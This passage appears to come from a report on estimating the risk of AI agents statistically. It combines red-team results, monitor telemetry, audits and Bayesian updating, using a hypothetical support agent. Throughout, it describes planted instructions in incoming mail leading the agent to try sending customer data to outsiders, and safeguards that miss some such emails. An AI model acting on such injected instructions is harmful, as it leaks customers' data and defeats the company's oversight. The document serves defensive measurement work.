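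That is 1 alert in 20,000 trajectories if OpenAI monitored 20 million, and 1 in 50,000 if it monitored 50 million. Many of the alerts came from deliberate internal red teaming, so the rate in ordinary work is lower by an unknown amount. The data also comes from coding by OpenAI's own employees, few of whom are likely to be attackers.

The zero at the top level could mean that no such behaviour occurred or that the monitor missed it. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches misbehaviour people notice, although its strength depends on the number of reports. If there were 20 reports, a monitor that catches only 86% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. Employee reports don't test whether the monitor catches misbehaviour that employees tend not to notice.

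### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. If the company knows both, it can work back from the flagged share to the true rate, as it can with a red-team judge:

True rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

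Suppose the company runs a detector for planted instructions on the incoming messages of all million runs, and it flags 5,000 messages, or 0.5%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.996, the true rate is 0.001 / 0.796, or 0.13%. That is about 1 message in 800, more than six times the exposure the company had assumed. With a specificity of 0.995, the estimate is zero, because the detector would flag 5,000 messages even if all million were harmless. Below 0.995, the formula gives a negative rate, a sign that chance or a wrong input has distorted the result.

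So a change of 0.001 in the specificity determines whether the estimate shows a serious problem or none. As with the judge, false alarms matter most when real cases are rare. The assumed exposure of 1 in 5,000 would fit a specificity of about 0.99516. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.60, with specificity at 0.996, only raises the estimate from 0.13% to 0.17%.

Measuring a specificity near 0.996 to within 0.001 takes about 15,000 messages that someone has confirmed are harmless, and even that margin leaves a range from zero to 0.25%. The messages should come from the company's own mail, because customers paste in order forms, error texts and forwarded threads that a test set may not include, and the detector could raise more false alarms on these.

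The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's study. If Claude wrongly labelled 1 in 125 reversible calls as irreversible, that alone would produce the whole 0.8%. Anthropic validated the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy constraints prevented its researchers from inspecting customers' calls. In the manual validation, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved but sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound.

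### Auditing by hand

The remedy is to have people check a sample of runs. A random sample is the simplest and needs no assumptions about where the problems are, but it is inefficient for rare events. If 1 message in 5,000 is planted, a random sample of 2,000 messages would contain an average of 0.4 planted messages.

A stratified audit divides the messages into groups and samples the suspicious ones more heavily. The company might use three groups:

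- **Flagged messages (5,000).** Staff read all of them, about 20 per working day, and find 160 planted instructions.
- **Unflagged messages from first-time senders that contain an email address (10,000).** Staff read a random 2,000 and find 6, which implies about 30 in the group. The 95% interval is wide, from about 11 to 65.
- **All other messages (985,000).** Staff read a random 1,000 and find none.

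To get the total, the company multiplies the share found in each group by the group's size and adds up the results. This gives 190 planted messages, or about 1 in 5,300. Without this weighting, the 166 planted instructions that staff found in the 8,000 messages they read would put the exposure at 2.1%, about a hundred times too high.

The audit also showed how accurate the detector was. The detector caught 160 of about 190 planted messages, a sensitivity of 84%, and raised 4,840 false alarms, a specificity of about 99.52%. Only 3.2% of its flags were correct, so counting every flag as an attack would have greatly overstated the number of attacks.

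The estimate for the third group is still the weakest. Finding no planted instructions in 1,000 messages rules out only rates above about 0.3%, so nearly 3,000 of the 985,000 messages could still contain them. No affordable audit of incoming mail would remove this uncertainty. But a planted instruction does no damage if the agent ignores it, so the company can count leaks by checking outgoing mails that carry customer data to an address not on that customer's file. There may be only a few thousand of these a year, few enough for staff to read them all. The same check also finds mixed-up records, where one customer's data is sent to another.

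Auditors miss things too, especially well-disguised instructions. If two people read some of the same messages without seeing each other's verdicts, their disagreements give a rough idea of how often this happens.

### Blocked actions have no outcome

When a safeguard blocks an email, the log can't show what would have happened if it had been sent. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The decision to block or allow determines which cases have a known outcome, so those cases are not a representative sample of all cases.

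Suppose the filter and the reviewer stopped 400 mails in a year. Planted instructions produced 13 of them, and the rest were ordinary replies that accidentally broke a rule. Another 3 harmful mails went out, and the company learned of them from complaints. The miss rate is 3 out of 16, or about 19%, because the ordinary replies were not attempted attacks. Dividing by all 403 mails would understate the miss rate at 0.7% and overstate the number of attempts, giving twice as many as there were planted messages.

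Reading the 400 mails would settle most cases, since a list of customers addressed to a stranger is easy to recognise. If a case is still unclear, the company can replay the blocked action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its systems with a dummy mail server. The replay shows whether the address worked, how many records the attachment held and whether a later control would have caught the mail. Replaying the recorded tool call is better than rerunning the agent, which may act differently the second time.

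Replaying a blocked action in a sandbox requires the customer data as it stood at the time of the block, and that data may have changed since. The replay can't show what an outsider would have done with the records. To learn what the agent would have done next, the company has to let it continue inside the sandbox, where it may recognise the simulation.

Another solution is to let a small random share of the actions that would be blocked go ahead, and use their outcomes to estimate those of the rest. No company should do this with customer data, but one might do it with refunds of a few dollars. OpenAI's monitor avoided the problem by reviewing actions after they happened, when their outcomes could be observed, but this meant it could not prevent the actions it flagged.

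The same selection biases severity estimates. If the filter catches large attachments more reliably than small ones, the leaks that get through will mostly be small. An average loss of $40,000 from those leaks is accurate while the filter is in place, but it would be too low for estimating the cost of removing the filter. Blocked attempts are also near misses, which can help estimate harms too rare to have occurred.

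### Public incident reports

Public lists of AI incidents add cases from other companies, but they usually give a count without the number of runs behind it. To turn the count into a rate, one has to supply two missing numbers:

Leaks per run = reported leaks / (share of leaks that get reported × number of runs)

Suppose a list contains 30 leaks by support agents in one year. If one leak in ten gets reported and the agents made 100 million runs, the rate is 3 leaks per million runs. If half get reported and the agents made a billion runs, the rate is 0.06 per million, fifty times lower. The list gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Anthropic's study can't supply the number of runs, because it gives shares of a sample of calls rather than the industry's total traffic. A rising count is equally hard to interpret, since it may only mean that more companies use agents or that more of them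 report leaks.

The mix of cases is probably unrepresentative too. An attack that exposes thousands of customers may reach the newspapers, while a record sent to the wrong customer usually leads only to an apology. In the support agent's model, attacks and misdirected records cause about the same number of leaks, but a public list would show mostly attacks. Average costs taken from the list would also be too high, because costly leaks are more likely to be reported.

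Incident reports are more useful for finding paths missing from a risk model and for showing how large a loss can get. They would be much more informative if they also gave the number of runs, as AISI's report did.

### What logging costs

Companies have reason not to keep most of the fields that help estimate exposure, the attempt rate and severity. OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default, citing storage costs, regulation and the need to give one group of people access to operational data and another access to user data. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the log, so the content can have its own access controls.

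Full logs for the support agent would take little storage, since a million runs at 50 kilobytes each take up 50 gigabytes. Privacy is the harder constraint, because a full log contains a second copy of the customer data the company is trying to protect. A thief who got the log would have more than any single email could leak. Deleting the text after 30 days reduces that danger. But if a customer complains about a leak after two months, the company may no longer be able to tell whether an attacker or a mix-up caused it, and so may not know which path to count it under.

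One compromise is to keep a few derived fields for every run, such as the tools called, the recipient's domain, the number of records attached and each safeguard's decision. The company would keep the full text only for runs that a detector flagged or a safeguard blocked, and for a random 1% of the others. Because it knows the sampling rate, it can count each sampled run as a hundred. If someone later builds a better detector, however, the company can search only 1% of its past unflagged runs for planted messages that the old one missed.

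## How are red-team results and telemetry combined in one estimate?

The company with the support agent can update each factor of its risk model with the relevant evidence, then multiply the updated factors. The usual method for a probability is the beta-binomial update, which needs only addition and division.

### Updating a probability from counts

Before any tests, the company doesn't know how often its agent will act on planted instructions, but it may know that similar agents did so about 10% of the time. A beta distribution can express this rough knowledge. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a / (a + b). We can treat a as the number of imaginary tests in which the agent acted on the instructions, and b as the number in which it didn't. Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 10% and carries the weight of ten tests. Ten tests are very little evidence, so the distribution is wide, with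 95% of it between 0.3% and 34%.

If the red team then gets s successes in n independent tests, the posterior is also a beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of the data. At an attempt rate of p, the prior density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and the probability of the data is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the result is proportional to p^(a + s − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − s − 1).

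The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed rate, weighted by a + b and n. If 3 of the first 10 attacks succeed, the posterior mean is 20%, halfway between the prior mean of 10% and the observed rate of 30%, because each has the weight of ten tests. After 300 tests, the prior has little effect on the posterior mean.

The weight given to a prior is a matter of judgement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests weighting each expert's estimate by the expert's confidence and treating that weight as the size of a hypothetical dataset. For example, an expert's estimate of 10%, if trusted as much as 100 tests, would contribute Beta(10, 90).

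### The support agent, factor by factor

Suppose the company releases a new version of its agent and starts a fresh estimate. The red team sends 300 planted messages, and the agent tries to send the data 24 times. Since 24 emails are too few to test the safeguards well, the testers rerun the successful attacks until they have 50 harmful emails. The filter and the reviewer together miss 10 of the 50. The reruns don't count towards the attempt rate, because they use only attacks that had already worked.

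The company estimates exposure from the log, which shows 40 planted messages in 200,000 runs after correcting for the detector's mistakes. Analysts often model a rate like this with a gamma distribution, which works in much the same way. Gamma(a, b) has a mean of a / b, and after k events in T runs it becomes Gamma(a + k, b + T). The company gives its original assumption of 1 in 5,000 the weight of one planted message in 5,000 runs.

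| Factor | Prior | Evidence | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Gamma(1, 5,000) | 40 planted messages in 200,000 runs | Gamma(41, 205,000) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 3,800 |
| Attempt rate | Beta(1, 9) | 24 attempts in 300 tests | Beta(25, 285) | 0.081 | 0.053 to 0.113 |
| Miss rate | Beta(2, 8) | 10 misses in 50 emails | Beta(12, 48) | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.31 |

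Multiplying the three means still gives 3.2 leaks per million runs. But each mean now has a range, and the company needs a range for the product too.

### From three ranges to one

Multiplying the three lower limits gives 0.8 leaks per million runs, and multiplying the three upper limits gives 9.3. This range is too wide, because the three factors are unlikely to all be near their lower limits or all be near their upper limits.

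A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one used in FAIR, gives a better estimate. It draws a value from each of the three posteriors, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. The middle 95% of the products falls between about 1.4 and 6.0 leaks per million runs.

This interval describes uncertainty about the long-run rate, but the number of leaks in a single year also varies by chance. To include that variation, the simulation draws a random number of leaks for each simulated rate. In a year of a million runs, the company should expect zero to about eight leaks.

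The simulation can also show which evidence to collect next. The miss rate accounts for roughly half of the uncertainty in the product. Testing 150 more harmful emails could take an afternoon, and if the safeguards missed them at the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 1.7 to 5.3. Logging another 1.8 million runs could take years and would narrow it less, to about 1.5 to 5.7.

Drawing the three values separately assumes that their errors are independent. If the red team's attacks were less well disguised than real ones, the estimates of both the attempt rate and the miss rate would be too low, and the simulated interval would be too narrow.

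### What goes wrong when the counts are pooled

Tripathi and colleagues give a shorter recipe for the likelihood of a threat. They put incidents and red-team evidence into a single beta-binomial ratio:

Updated likelihood = (a + events) / (a + b + trials)

Suppose the company applies this to all its data, counting the 24 successful attacks as events and both the 300 tests and the 200,000 runs as trials. None of the runs led to a known leak. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, the ratio is 25 / 200,310, or about 1.2 in 10,000.

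All the events in this rate come from tests in which every message was planted, while nearly all the trials come from runs in which nobody attacked, so the rate doesn't measure anything meaningful. The attempt rate is about 650 times higher. The rate of attempts per run is about 1.6 in 100,000, and the rate of leaks per run is lower still.

The pooled ratio also depends on how many messages the red team sent. If it had sent 3,000 and succeeded 240 times, the agent's attempt rate would still be 8%, but the pooled ratio would rise almost tenfold, to 1.2 in 1,000. If a company pools its counts, its estimated risk will rise and fall with the amount of testing it does.

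Tripathi and colleagues define trials as the trials or opportunities for the threat class in question, and they leave the exact estimator to whoever implements the model. Read carefully, this definition avoids the error, because only the 40 runs with a planted message gave the agent an opportunity to follow one. The company could therefore add those 40 runs to the 300 tests when it estimates the attempt rate. But the definition is easy to misread because their formula uses one likelihood for both whether a threat is relevant and whether it materialises. Keeping exposure and the attempt rate as separate factors, each with its own denominator, prevents this confusion.

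### Giving tests less weight than real use

Even with the right denominator, a test may deserve less weight than a real case. Suppose the agent acted on 6 of the 40 real planted messages in the log, or 15%, compared with 8% in the tests. If the counts were added together, the combined estimate would depend mostly on the 300 tests, although the company cares about the 40 real messages.

One remedy is a power prior, which raises the probability of the test data to a power w between 0 and 1 before combining it with the rest of the evidence. For counts, this means multiplying successes and failures by w. At w = 0.2, the 300 tests count as 60 tests with 4.8 successes.

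| Weight of each test | Posterior for the attempt rate | Mean | Leaks per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(31, 319) | 0.089 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | Beta(11.8, 98.2) | 0.107 | 4.3 |
| 0 | Beta(7, 43) | 0.140 | 5.6 |

The choice of w changes the estimate by more than half, so the company should report the result for several values. It can choose w partly from how the tests were done. If the 300 messages were variations on 60 templates, they contain less information than 300 independent attacks, and a weight near 0.2 might be reasonable. To help choose w, it can also compare red-team rates for earlier versions of the agent with the rates it later saw in use. A similar weight can discount old data.

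Giving red-team results a low weight widens the interval but doesn't correct any bias in them. Without the 40 real cases, the estimated attempt rate would be about 8% at either weight. If the red team's attacks were far better than real attackers', the estimate would still be biased at the lower weight. Reweighting the results by type of attack, as described earlier, addresses that bias.

### Borrowing from similar tools

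The company may also have tools it has barely tested. Suppose it adds a chat tool, and the agent misuses it in 2 of 10 tests. The company could estimate a 20% attempt rate from those tests alone, but that is very little data. If it pools them with the mail tool's tests, it assumes that both tools have the same attempt rate.

A hierarchical model falls between these two. It assumes each tool has its own attempt rate, drawn from a common distribution that the model estimates using data from all the tools. The method is well established in engineering, and the review *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment* lists hierarchical modelling of variability among its main topics.

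Suppose the company has tested a dozen tools and their rates cluster around 8%, so that the common distribution is close to Beta(4, 46). The chat tool's estimate is then (4 + 2) / (50 + 10), or 10%. The mail tool, with 24 successes in 300 tests, stays at 8%. If the dozen rates were more scattered, the common distribution would be broader, perhaps Beta(0.8, 9.2), and the chat tool's estimate would be 14%. The data from the other tools therefore determines how far the chat tool's rate moves towards the average. (A full analysis would also include the uncertainty in the common distribution.)

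This helps only if the tools are similar. If the chat tool posts messages immediately while every other tool asks for confirmation, its high rate may be real, but the model will still lower the estimate. Someone has to decide which tools belong in the same group before fitting the model.

### How nuclear analysts do it

Nuclear risk analysts have long had the same problem. Pumps rarely fail to start at any single power plant, so the plant's own records give a poor estimate of the failure rate. Data from the whole industry is more plentiful but includes plants with different equipment and maintenance.

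Nuclear risk analysts use the industry's experience as a prior and update it with a plant's own record. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* provides beta distributions for failures on demand, such as a pump that doesn't start, and gamma distributions for rates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses these distributions in its risk models of US commercial plants.

For example, a pump might have a prior of Beta(2, 998), which has a mean of 1 failure in 500 starts. If a plant then records 1 failure in 300 starts, the posterior is Beta(3, 1,297), with a mean of 1 in 433. The estimate stays close to the industry average because a single failure is weak evidence.

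Now suppose the plant records 6 failures in 300 starts. The update gives 1 in 163, which fits neither the industry's 1 in 500 nor the plant's 1 in 50. Under the prior, the probability of six or more failures was about 1 in 1,000. The plant's pumps probably differ from the industry's in some way, and an engineer should find out why before anyone uses the average. *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, in which Ma and co-authors compiled the industry figures, cautions users to test whether the prior and the plant's data are consistent before combining them.

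The support agent's company could copy the method, using results for similar agents as the prior and its own tests and logs in place of the plant data. But companies that deploy agents have no record of failures and opportunities for failure comparable to the one for nuclear plants. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, also from Idaho National Laboratory, is the third update of an analysis that originally relied mostly on data from 1998 to 2002. Unlike a pump, an agent may also start to fail more often once somebody learns how to make it fail.

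### Bayesian networks and SaferAI's method

Updating each factor separately works well when the factors are few and nearly independent. When several factors share a cause, a Bayesian network can represent their dependence. In this type of diagram, each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another.

For the support agent, it would be useful to add a node for attack quality, with arrows to both the attempt rate and the miss rate. Suppose half of planted messages are clumsy and half are well disguised. The agent acts on 1% of the clumsy ones and 15% of the disguised ones, and the safeguards miss 6% and 21% of the resulting emails. The network then gives a 1.6% chance that a planted message causes a leak. Multiplying the average attempt rate, 8%, by the simple average of the two miss rates, 13.5%, would give 1.1% and understate the risk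 by a third, because almost all attempts come from disguised messages, which the safeguards miss more often.

A network can also work backwards from an outcome to its causes, which Jackson and colleagues call diagnostic reasoning. The estimated chance that a planted message is well disguised rises from 50% to 98% if the message causes a leak.

The organisation SaferAI has built networks of this kind for misuse of AI in cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They combine the steps with three kinds of gate:

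- **AND** means that every step must succeed, so the network multiplies their probabilities.
- **OR** means that one success is enough and the attacker can try every option. With independent chances of 10% and 20%, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.
- **CHOICE** means that one success is enough but the attacker can try only one option. With the same chances and an even choice between them, the result is 15%.

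Most of the values come from expert judgement because measurements are missing. Murray and colleagues considered using red-team results but found red teaming expensive, specific to one model and soon out of date, and they judged incident reports too scarce. They used benchmark scores instead, asking experts to estimate each factor for attackers with a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence in that range, then estimated again after discussing the answers with the other experts. Beta distributions represent the probabilities, and a related distribution, PERT, represents quantities such as the number of attackers. A simulation like the support agent's then combines the factors. Each draw takes all its values from a single expert so that one person's related judgements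 stay together.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and 9 of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. The answers were uneven. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same value for every level of capability.

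To cover the other attacks, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five security experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

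For the support agent, this suggests that a language model could supply a prior for a missing attempt rate or miss rate, weighted low enough that a few dozen tests would override it. The model would be a poor source for the number of attackers or the size of a loss. Even if its estimates closely match those of experts, both could be wrong, as the methodology paper acknowledges. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

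### Updating severity

Severity is harder to update than the other factors because a few large losses can dominate the average. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the human experts' estimates produced a distribution of total risk so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. An estimate based only on typical outcomes would have been far below that mean.

In the earlier support agent example, leaks cost $40,000 on average because one in 100 costs $3.01 million. Suppose the company then has ten ordinary leaks that cost $10,000 each. These are almost no evidence against a rare large leak, because the original estimate gave a 90% chance that ten leaks in a row would be ordinary. The company therefore has little reason to cut its severity estimate from $40,000 to $10,000.

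A better approach is to update the share of large leaks separately from their size. With a prior of Beta(1, 99) for the share, ten ordinary leaks lower it from 1% to 0.91%, and the estimated average loss falls only to about $37,000. If one of the ten had been large, the share would have risen to 1.8% and the estimated average loss to about $65,000, while the raw average of the ten leaks would have been $310,000.

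Neither calculation estimates how much a large leak would cost. If it cost $6.01 million instead of $3.01 million, the average loss would be $70,000, and no number of ordinary leaks would reveal the difference. The red team can help by finding how many records an attack could reach. If the agent can open only 100 customer records per run, a loss in the millions is much less plausible, and the company can lower the upper limit before a large leak happens.

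Murray and colleagues expect the SaferAI method to underestimate total risk where very large losses are possible, because its experts give a range for the average loss rather than for the spread of individual losses. They recommend modelling very large losses separately.

### Checking the estimate against outcomes

The company can compare the number of leaks the model predicts with the number that occur. Leaving aside mixed-up records, the model predicts 0.65 leaks in 200,000 runs. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.65), or about 0.52. Seeing no leaks in that many runs is therefore unsurprising, and updating the model with that result lowers the estimate only from 3.2 to 3.0 leaks per million runs.

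The model predicts 6.5 leaks in 2 million runs. With the three factors at their posterior means, the chance of seeing none is about 0.0016. Allowing for uncertainty in the factors raises that chance to about 0.009, because the true rate may be well below 3.2 per million runs. Zero leaks in 2 million runs would still be strong evidence that something in the model is wrong.

A count of zero leaks doesn't show which of the three factors is wrong, because the expected count is their product and halving any one of them has the same effect. Leaks may also have happened without anyone noticing. If the company learns of only one leak in ten, it should expect 0.65 known leaks in 2 million runs, and the chance of none is back to 0.52. The model then needs a fourth factor, the probability that the company finds out about a leak.

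Updating all three factors together gives a new estimate for each but doesn't show which one was too high. Assuming that the company would have noticed every leak, zero leaks in 2 million runs would lower the miss rate from 0.20 to about 0.15, the attempt rate from 0.081 to about 0.07, and exposure from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 5,500. The miss rate changes most only because it was the least certain before the update. Nothing in the data shows that the safeguards work better than the tests suggested, so a company that dropped its reviewer because of the lower miss rate could be making a serious mistake.

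The intermediate events in the log are much more informative. The table below shows what the company should expect in 2 million runs under different explanations.

| Explanation | Planted messages | Attempts | Blocked emails | Known leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 400 | 32 | 26 | 6.5 |
| Exposure is a tenth of the estimate | 40 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| The attempt rate is a tenth of the estimate | 400 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
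| The miss rate is a tenth of the estimate | 400 | 32 | 32 | 0.6 |
| Leaks happen but nobody notices | 400 | 32 | 26 | 0 |

If the log contains 400 planted messages and 30 attempts, all 30 of them blocked, the miss rate is the factor to correct. Adding the 30 blocked emails to the earlier 50 gives Beta(12, 78), with a mean of 0.13. The company still has to find out why the filter missed a smaller share of emails than it did in the tests. The filter may have improved since then, or real attackers may write emails that are easier to catch than the red team's.

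If the log contains 32 attempts but only 26 blocks, someone should look at the other six emails. The hardest case is a planted message that the detector misses, followed by an email that looks like an ordinary reply. Neither would be counted in the table, so the company would have to audit outgoing mail to find them.

SaferAI's networks can't trace errors back in this way. Each step's probability depends only on the previous step and the benchmark score, which is enough to compute the chance that a whole attack succeeds. But Murray, Quarks and colleagues point out that the networks can't support arbitrary inference, such as calculating how likely one step was to succeed given that another did. To learn from its outcomes, a company needs a model whose intermediate steps match events it can log.

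The estimate may also be wrong because the model is missing an attack path. For example, attackers may have moved from email to shared documents, which the model doesn't include. Adjusting the mail filter's miss rate wouldn't account for these attacks, because they never pass through the filter. Jackson and colleagues warn that these models need regular reviews of their structure as well as their parameters.

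## What can be inferred when no harm has been seen?

The support agent can also delete a customer's records when the customer asks. Suppose it has done this 10,000 times, and staff who checked every deletion found that it never deleted the wrong customer's records. The company knows how this harm could happen, because the agent sometimes confuses customers with similar names when it sends mail. But the company has no wrong deletions from which to estimate a failure rate, and it can't assume the rate is zero, since the observed rate was already zero after the first deletion.

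### The rule of three

A clean record can still rule out high failure rates. If each deletion independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance that all n deletions go right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 deletions with no observed harm, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300.

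If the true rate of harm were above 1 in 3,300, the chance of seeing no harm would have been less than 5%. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 3,300 also depends on what the company believed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

The bound holds only for the mix of cases it was calculated from. If 1 deletion in 100 involves two customers with similar names, only about 100 of the 10,000 deletions gave the agent a real chance to pick the wrong customer. For those cases, the bound on the error rate is 3%. If the company then buys a competitor and similar names become ten times as common, the bound per deletion rises from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 330, even though the agent has still made no errors.

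The bound also assumes that staff would have noticed a wrong deletion. If they notice only half of them, it doubles to 6/n.

### How the prior affects the answer

To include deletions in its risk model, the company needs an expected rate as well as an upper bound. With the beta-binomial update, n clean trials turn a prior of Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + n), whose mean is a / (a + b + n). When n is large, this is close to a/n, so the estimate is proportional to a, the number of imaginary failures in the prior.

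Two common priors for someone who knows nothing about the rate are Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, and Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior. Both have a mean of 50%. After 10,000 clean deletions, the first gives an expected rate of 1 in 10,000 and the second gives 1 in 20,000. Beta(0.1, 0.9) would give 1 in 100,000. The choice of prior matters much less with the red team's 24 successes in 300 tests, where the first two priors would give 8.3% and 8.1%.

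The upper bound is less sensitive to the choice of prior. There is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 3,300 under Beta(1, 1), which agrees with the rule of three, and below 1 in 5,200 under the Jeffreys prior. A company that has seen no failures should therefore report both the upper bound and the expected rate, and state the prior used for each.

### Proving that failures are very rare

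Engineers had this problem with aircraft software long before anyone had it with AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect operation says about the future. They assumed that failures occur at a constant unknown rate and that the observer starts with no knowledge of it. The probability of surviving a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, is then:

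Probability of no failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. In the same way, the support agent has about an even chance of making at least one wrong deletion in its next 10,000. (Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance is 29%.)

A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By this formula, establishing even a median time to failure of a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that testing alone cannot show such reliability. If engineers need a median of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe in that median before they start testing.

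A developer's good record is a weak basis for that belief. If all n of a developer's earlier projects met the requirement, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system misses its requirement. That is a lot of doubt when the requirement is at most one failure in a billion hours. Even the 92% assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones.

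The RAND Corporation reached a similar result for self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recounts. RAND calculated that a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate a rate at least that low with 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

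A company can test agents far faster than cars because it can run many copies in a sandbox at once. After 300,000 sandbox deletions without harm, the bound would fall to 1 in 100,000. But that bound would apply only to the sandbox's mix of customers and requests, and making that mix realistic is harder than running the tests.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, but few people can justify a complete prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues develop a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend. For the support agent, this might be "we are 90% confident that wrong deletions happen no more than once in 100,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the company's claim after the test results.

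When there have been no failures, the worst prior puts all its weight on two rates. The 90% goes on exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest rate that the statement allows. The remaining 10% goes just above the rate the company wants to rule out, where a clean record is hardest to distinguish from luck. If θ is the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than the target ε, the confidence that it is no higher than p after n clean trials is at least:

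θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table shows what the support agent's 10,000 clean deletions would then establish with 95% confidence.

| Method | Upper bound on wrong deletions |
|---|---|
| Rule of three | 1 in 3,300 |
| Conservative inference, 90% confident in the target beforehand | 1 in 11,800 |
| Conservative inference, 10% confident in the target beforehand | 1 in 1,900 |

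Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. Someone who was 90% confident that a car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million clean miles, instead of RAND's 275 million, to show that it was at least as safe as they are. Someone who was 10% confident would need 476 million. The method therefore only partly answers Littlewood and Strigini, because strong prior confidence reduces the evidence needed but the method doesn't provide that confidence. The company also can't use the method to claim a rate below the target of 1 in 100,000, however many clean deletions it records, because the prior statement doesn't distinguish between rates below that.

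For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. The support agent's company could similarly use a fixed check that refuses a deletion unless the customer number matches the one on the request. This check is simple enough to test thoroughly, and 90% confidence in it might be reasonable. Justifying 90% confidence in the language model alone would be much harder.

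The prior that is worst for an upper bound is not the worst for an expected rate, so assessors also have to choose the worst prior for the quantity they care about. Zhao and colleagues warn that using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic. In the support agent's case, with 90% confidence beforehand, the highest possible expected rate after 10,000 clean deletions is about 1 in 72,000. The company should use that figure in its risk model, and 1 in 11,800 when it has to state an upper bound.

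Later work extends the method to less ideal evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines failure-free driving in one season as evidence about another, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent. When records don't show which type of failure occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence under every possible classification and using the lowest.

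### How far a clean test should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test that finds no failures favours one failure rate over another. Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget.

Take a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and two possible harm rates, 0.001 and 0.0005. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

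Likelihood ratio = [(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 = 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence for either rate. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%. The closeness of the rates only partly explains this small effect. Even if the lower rate were zero, the ratio would be 0.59 and the probability 37%.

Kaur also calculates how many clean prompts it takes to shift the odds by a given factor. Each row of the table compares a rate with an alternative half as high.

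| Higher harm rate | To halve its odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

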